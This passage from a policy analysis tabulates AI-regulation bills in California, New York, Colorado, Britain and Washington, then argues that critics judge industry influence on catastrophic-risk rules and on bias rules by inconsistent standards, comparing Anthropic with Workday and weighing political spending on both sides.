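| SB 1047 (catastrophic risk) | Weakened, then vetoed | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors; Anthropic sought amendments | Lobbying | Depends on whether audits would have prevented harm |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (catastrophic risk) | Light duties | Several developers | Lobbying | Depends on the same question |
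| AB 1018 (bias) | Weakened; no Senate vote | More than 70 opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce | Lobbying | Plausibly, for the dropped assessments |
| California's privacy rules (partly bias) | A narrower scope | Business groups and Governor Newsom | Comments and a letter | Plausibly |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (mainly catastrophic risk) | Voluntary reviews and a registry of auditors | OpenAI supported both | Public support | Too early to judge |
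| Federal retreat from disparate impact (bias) | Weaker enforcement | President Trump; no company's role shown | Executive orders and agency rules | Yes for jobs, disputed for credit |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (both) | Bias left out of its work | The technology secretary; no company's role shown | Ministerial decision | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act, June draft (both) | Not introduced as a whole | Many technology companies wanted an override | Lobbying | Disputed |
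| FRONTIER Act (catastrophic risk) | Pending | Its two sponsors; no company's role shown | Legislation | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic's federal draft (catastrophic risk) | Not introduced | Anthropic | Confidential advocacy | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act; arguable compared with no law |

The entry for the June draft depends partly on how much state law would survive. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, thinks existing state laws on AI in employment are "highly likely to remain intact", though laws on how developers train hiring tools seem less likely to survive.

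In six rows, companies pressed for lighter rules and the result was probably or plausibly against the public interest. All six results weakened protections against bias. No row establishes capture by exclusion, the form critics most often allege against catastrophic-risk rules.

The last column is easier to fill in for bias rules because older discrimination law supplies a standard, so the six rows don't prove that companies capture bias rules more often. If a 1975 federal law had banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, the weakening of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act might look as bad as what happened in Colorado.

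### Fair differences and double standards

When a rule concerns catastrophic risk, it is reasonable to suspect first that it serves to keep out competitors. A handful of frontier developers could gain from that, as Stigler's theory requires, and some of them have asked for regulation. Bias rules mostly apply to employers, lenders and landlords in many different markets, and a bank gains nothing when a landlord has to pay for an audit. Trade associations for these groups have usually opposed bias rules, so it is natural to suspect industry of weakening them.

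If a developer's support for a rule counts as evidence that the rule shuts out competitors, its opposition should count as evidence against that. Most of the large developers opposed SB 1047, for example, which should weaken that claim about the bill. If support and opposition both counted in favour of the accusation, no position a developer took could count against it.

Compliance costs do not justify the difference either. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, whereas Colorado's 2024 act had no exemption for small developers, so the bias rule could have excluded more competitors. Yet the critics who worry most about exclusion directed the capture charge at Anthropic. The same charge would have failed in Colorado, because industry fought the act and so showed no intent to capture regulation, but it deserved the same examination.

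Anthropic and Workday are the clearest pair to compare. Each is a large company that supported a rule after setting up its own programme for the kind of risk the rule covers. A White House adviser accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, while nobody of similar rank seems to have accused Workday of trying to exclude competitors. Workday's template and Anthropic's leaked federal draft both give some reason to suspect an attempt to weaken rules instead. A critic who counts support for a convenient rule as capture should accuse both companies. If the critic also requires proof of intent and harm, there is not yet enough evidence to accuse either.

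Critics can apply the same check to political spending. Andreessen accused others of using fear to obtain favourable rules, then gave $25 million to a network that wants rules favourable to investors like him. This doesn't make his accusation false, but Wei and colleagues are right to question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations serve their own interests. Public First's support for Bores doesn't prove capture either, because people who sincerely feared a catastrophe would have supported him as readily as people who wanted to burden Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic had also criticised the RAISE Act's original fines as a risk to smaller companies, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to exclude them.

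Supporters of regulation are not always even-handed either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Yet Fortune (2026) reported in June that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million. Birhane and colleagues list large companies organising small ones to oppose a rule as a mechanism of capture, but they have no matching category for audit firms that campaign for compulsory audits. They also treat complaints about inconsistent rules as a narrative that justifies capture, although a small vendor selling in twenty states may have real trouble following twenty different laws.
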